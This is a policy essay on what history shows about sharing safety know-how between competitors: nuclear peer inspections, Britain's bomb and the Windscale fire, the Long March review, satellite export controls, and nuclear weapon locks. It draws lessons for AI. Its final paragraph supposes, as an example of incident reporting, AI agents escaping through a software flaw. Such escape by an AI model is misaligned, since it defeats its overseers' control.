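American reactors did become more reliable. Emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s, and the average plant's output rose from under 60 percent of its maximum to about 90 percent. Because every operator joined at the same time, there are no outsiders to compare them with. The regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and some poorly performing plants closed. From the late 1990s, many plants passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety did not get worse at these plants and improved by some measures, perhaps because a plant earns nothing while it is shut down.

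Peer inspections can also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The institute had been inspecting plants for more than 20 years by then. Since its reports are confidential, outsiders can't judge how often it catches such problems in time.

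AI developers share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's disaster would hurt the others. But when the institute began, most of its members were regional monopolies that sold electricity to different customers, so an operator lost nothing by showing a visiting engineer how its plant worked. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers watch its staff would reveal its next product. Developers would more easily accept inspection by independent evaluators than by competitors, but evaluators too would need a regulator that could act on what they found.

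## What happened when states cut off technical cooperation?

Governments have also cut off technical cooperation with other countries, usually to keep a lead or protect military secrets. In three cases where the United States did this, the country that lost access built the technology itself. It is less clear how much the cut-off slowed that country down, or whether it would have built less if cooperation had continued.

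### The Atomic Energy Act and Britain's bomb

British scientists helped the United States build the first atomic bombs. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain merged its project with the American one, and its leaders expected the two countries to keep sharing information after the war. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime promises to Britain when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a class of secrets called "restricted data", which covered the manufacture of nuclear weapons and materials. It barred officials from sharing these secrets with any other country, including allies.

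Hampshire (2022) writes in *The story of the Windscale Piles* that the end of collaboration made the British government feel it had to go its own way. The dates suggest that it might have done so anyway. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, set up a committee on nuclear weapons in August 1945, a year before the US Atomic Energy Act cut off cooperation. The chiefs of staff recommended in July 1946 that Britain acquire nuclear weapons, shortly before the president signed the act. William Penney, who led the weapons work, argued that a first-class power had to be able to make an atomic bomb. Ministers also already feared that the United States would withdraw from world affairs and leave Britain to face an aggressor alone, and the act strengthened that fear.

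Continued cooperation might still have made the British programme smaller. In 1949 the two governments discussed a plan to make most of the bombs in America and keep some in Britain. The talks collapsed early in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Britain's Harwell nuclear research centre, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

Fuchs had worked on the American bomb during the war as part of the British team. His case supports the reasoning behind the act, since a partner's poor security had exposed American secrets. But he had begun passing them to the Soviet Union before Congress acted, and the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. The act therefore came too late to protect much of the information it was meant to keep secret.

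Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, less than six years after ministers formally decided to build one. America's wartime Manhattan Project had taken about three years, with far more money. American help would probably have saved Britain some time, but nobody can say how much.

### The Windscale piles

To make plutonium for its bombs, Britain built two reactors, known as piles, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England. Each was a large block of graphite with uranium fuel in horizontal channels. The Americans cooled their plutonium reactors with water, but these reactors could run out of control if the water failed, so they needed remote sites. Hampshire notes that Britain was short of suitable land, and the designers chose air cooling instead. Fans blew air through each pile and up a chimney more than 100 metres tall, so if the fuel caught fire, the air would carry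 radioactive dust outside.

The graphite was a second danger. Neutrons knock its atoms out of place, which stores energy that can later escape as a sudden burst of heat. The operators heated the pile from time to time to release the energy gradually. British engineers had little experience of the problem when they built the piles.

Some American knowledge reached the British despite the act. American scientists warned that the stored energy could start a fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a young scientist, Terence Price, calculated what a fire in the pile would do, and a senior engineer told him that nobody could filter two tons of air a second. John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, then returned from a visit to the United States convinced that the chimneys needed filters. By then construction was so far along that the filters had to go on top. During the 1957 fire,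 the filters caught about 95 percent of the radioactive dust.

From 1954 Britain also wanted a hydrogen bomb quickly, because a ban on nuclear tests seemed possible. The programme needed tritium, a form of hydrogen, and didn't have time to build a new reactor to make it. Staff loaded Pile No. 1 with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily, and cut back the cooling fins on the fuel to increase production. Parts of the pile became hotter than its designers had intended, and the instruments were in the wrong places to detect it. Technical staff warned of the danger, but their superiors overruled them.

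On 7 October 1957 the operators began another release of stored energy. It seemed to have stopped too early, so they heated the pile again the next day. By 10 October the fuel was on fire. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, put the fire out on 11 October by flooding the pile with water and shutting off the air. Radioactive iodine had spread over the surrounding farmland, so the authorities banned the sale of local milk. A government report in 1988 estimated that the fire would cause about 100 fatal cancers, but later studies of people in the area have not found the expected increase in cancers.

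### How much the cut-off contributed to the fire

Penney led the official inquiry, which reported within weeks. He concluded that the operators had applied the second heating "too soon and too rapidly", and criticised technical and organisational weaknesses. The government kept his report secret and published a shorter account that partly blamed the staff.

Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's nuclear programme, later defended the operators. *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998) reports that she called the fire "an accident waiting to happen". She also thought its precise cause was still unclear. David Mosey, who spent 30 years in the Canadian nuclear industry, pointed out that the operators' only written guidance for this difficult procedure was a memo of fewer than a hundred words.

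The act contributed much more to some of these problems than to others:

| What made the fire more likely | Contribution of the 1946 act |
|---|---|
| Air cooling | Little, because Britain lacked a good site for water-cooled reactors |
| Inexperience with graphite | Some, because Americans had more experience, though their warnings got through |
| Making tritium in Pile No. 1 | Considerable, because Britain could not obtain it from the United States |
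| Haste to test a hydrogen bomb | Some, because Britain hoped that success would restore cooperation |
| Poor instruments, poor instructions and ignored warnings | None directly |

The entry on tritium is based on what happened after cooperation resumed, when the United States sent Britain several kilograms of tritium in exchange for plutonium. If it had done so a few years earlier, Windscale's managers would not have had to make tritium in a pile designed for something else. But Britain could also have delayed its bomb test, and its officials decided against that. They hurried partly because they hoped to win back American help, but also for national status and because they expected a test ban.

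Cooperation also gave the government a reason to hide the accident. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, was close to restoring the nuclear partnership with the United States when the pile caught fire, and Barnaby reports that he worried a great deal about the American reaction. Arnold found Macmillan's copy of Penney's report with notes in red on every page. The public could not read the full report until 1988. A government that offers cooperation only to partners who appear competent therefore gives them a reason to conceal their mistakes.

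People still learned from the fire. Britain set up an independent nuclear inspectorate, which one of Windscale's former managers later ran. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) credits the fire with inspiring later studies of how small faults and human error combine to cause reactor accidents. The fire also damaged the reputation of the American nuclear industry, which had not caused it. About a decade later, Glenn Seaborg, the US government's chief nuclear adviser, complained that opponents of nuclear power "always go back to Windscale".

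### The return of cooperation in 1958

Britain tested a successful thermonuclear design in November 1957 and a better one the following April. According to Barnaby, these tests largely convinced the Americans that the British would again be useful partners. Congress changed the law to let the president share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. In July 1958 the two countries signed an agreement, still in force, to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

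This condition rewarded Britain for the weapons work that the act had failed to prevent. If Britain had accepted the cut-off and built nothing, it would not have qualified for help in 1958. Once it qualified, it adopted an American warhead design for its main hydrogen bomb, so much of its own design work served only to prove that it could do the work. The cut-off had also left the United States with little say over how Britain ran its reactors. Under the agreement, Britain came to depend on American designs and materials, which gave Washington more influence than it had when it refused to share them.

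### The Long March investigation

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket veered off course just after lift-off and hit a hillside near a village. The crash killed at least six people and destroyed Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover another launch, so engineers from Loral, its American rival Hughes and other companies examined China's investigation.

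The Chinese engineers had traced the failure to one part of the rocket's guidance system. The reviewers doubted this and suggested checking another part, where the engineers later found the fault. Loral sent the review to China before the US government had decided whether to allow this.

The insurers saw this as a safety investigation, but satellite rockets and long-range missiles have much in common, and a more reliable guidance system is useful in both. A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that the advice could make Chinese missiles more reliable. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the committee's report for weak evidence and overstated conclusions. Loral settled with the government for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million in 2003. The second settlement also covered help that Hughes had given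 after an earlier failure.

Long March rockets then flew about 75 times without a failure, from October 1996 to August 2009. The review may have helped, but it concerned one fault in one type of rocket, and China had also tightened its quality control after the accident. Penalising the companies could not undo the advice they had already given, but it probably deterred others from offering similar help.

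### Satellites without American parts

In 1998 Congress ordered the government to treat commercial communications satellites as weapons for export purposes, and the change took effect in March 1999. An American company then needed a State Department licence to sell a satellite even to an ally, and often to discuss its technical details with a foreign customer or insurer. A satellite built in Europe came under the same rules if it contained even one controlled American part.

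American companies' share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 83 percent before the change to about 50 percent afterwards, by one widely quoted count. The rules may not have caused the whole fall, because demand also collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended in 2000, and European manufacturers had merged into larger and stronger companies.

Judging by a survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, export controls explain roughly half of the decline. American space companies reported that the controls had cost them nearly $600 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. Large satellites sold for $150 million to $200 million each, so the lost sales were equivalent to three or four satellites a year. The world ordered about 20 in a typical year, so a drop of 33 percentage points in market share amounts to six or seven. The controls may explain less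 than half of the decline, because companies that want looser rules have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

The rules also gave foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, offered satellites that it said contained no restricted American components. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Apstar 6, in April 2005. China also began building communications satellites for other countries and launching them on its own rockets, starting with Nigeria in 2007 and Venezuela in 2008.

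The State Department never accepted that the French satellites were free of controlled parts. It fined Aeroflex, an American supplier, $8 million for selling some of the components, and Thales Alenia ended the product line in 2013. So the United States could still enforce its rules against a foreign company that depended on a few American suppliers, but it could not use them to restrict satellites that China built without American parts.

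The restrictions aimed directly at China worked best. Chinese rockets have launched no American-built communications satellites since 1999, so China lost launch contracts and the meetings where American engineers might give advice ended. The restrictions on allies did much less for security. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments concluded that most communications satellites could safely be removed from the weapons list. Congress allowed the change in 2013 but kept the ban on exports to China.

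### The Wolf Amendment and China's space station

In 2011 Congress barred NASA from using its funds for direct cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese organisations without special clearance, which involves the FBI and Congress. The rule is named after Frank Wolf, the congressman who proposed it, and Congress has renewed it every year since. Its supporters wanted to stop China from acquiring American technology and objected to China's human rights record.

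China now has its own space station, Tiangong. It launched the core module in April 2021, added two laboratories in 2022, and has kept astronauts on board for most of the time since. The dates make it implausible that the amendment led China to build the station, although critics of the law sometimes say it did. China approved its crewed space programme in 1992, with a station as the eventual goal. It launched its first small space laboratory five months after the amendment became law, so the hardware must have been almost ready when the law passed.

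The earlier decision to keep China out of the International Space Station may have mattered more. China had publicly expressed interest in joining by 2007, but the United States opposed its participation. Russia had planned a successor to its Mir station, but joined the international project in 1993 and contributed a module originally built for that successor. If China had been allowed to join early enough, it might also have contributed to the shared station instead of building its own. But China also wanted independent access to space for prestige and defence, which it would not have had as a partner dependent on American approval.

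The amendment has therefore had no clear effect on Chinese progress in crewed spaceflight. It may have kept particular technologies from China, but that would be hard to see from outside. It has certainly reduced US influence, since NASA has had no say in who visits Tiangong or which experiments fly there.

Some safety contacts survived. In 2021 NASA exchanged data with China's space agency to keep their spacecraft around Mars from colliding. In October 2025 a NASA official said the Chinese agency had, for the first time, warned NASA of a possible collision between satellites and offered to move its own satellite. Such a warning requires only a spacecraft's position and path, which reveal little about how it works.

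### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has also helped an enemy make its nuclear weapons safer. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the correct code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, which a rogue officer or an ally's soldiers might otherwise have been able to use.

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans and start a war. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would learn of them. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as an example of a country making its competitor safer to protect itself.

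The idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons was easy to share because it revealed almost nothing about how to build a bomb. The locks therefore largely avoided the trade-off between sharing technology and preserving a lead. In the satellite case, the useful advice concerned the guidance system itself, so it could improve a missile as well as a satellite launcher. But a government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons over more bases and keep more of them ready to fire, which may cancel part of the gain in safety.

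How much the Soviet Union gained is uncertain. It already kept its weapons under tight central control and later had blocking devices of its own, which it might have developed without American hints. The episode shows that bitter rivals can share a safety principle at little risk, though it doesn't establish that sharing this one prevented an accident.

More advanced locks are harder to share because they are built deep into the weapon, and a detailed explanation could expose its design or help someone defeat the lock. In the 1990s the United States reportedly refused China's request for help with such locks, fearing it would reveal too much about American weapons. Yet American and Chinese experts cooperated on less sensitive nuclear matters. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China started far behind in nuclear science,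 power and safety and was eager to learn.

The two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security near Beijing in 2016. By 2026, strategic competition had derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Such contacts may be worth keeping even when they produce little. RAND concludes from the history of the locks that experts who already know each other can be critical to later cooperation.

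RAND applies the same history to AI. To protect itself, the United States may want Chinese AI to be safer, but technical help with safety could also make Chinese models more capable. RAND suggests it may be wiser to discuss risk management and incident reporting instead of technical matters.

The Long March case shows that incident reporting can turn into technical help. The reviewers began with an accident report and ended up telling China where to look for a fault in its guidance system. A safer exchange would cover only what happened and how others could protect themselves. For example, an American developer could warn a Chinese developer that AI agents had escaped through a particular flaw in widely used software, without helping the Chinese developer find out why its own training runs kept failing.
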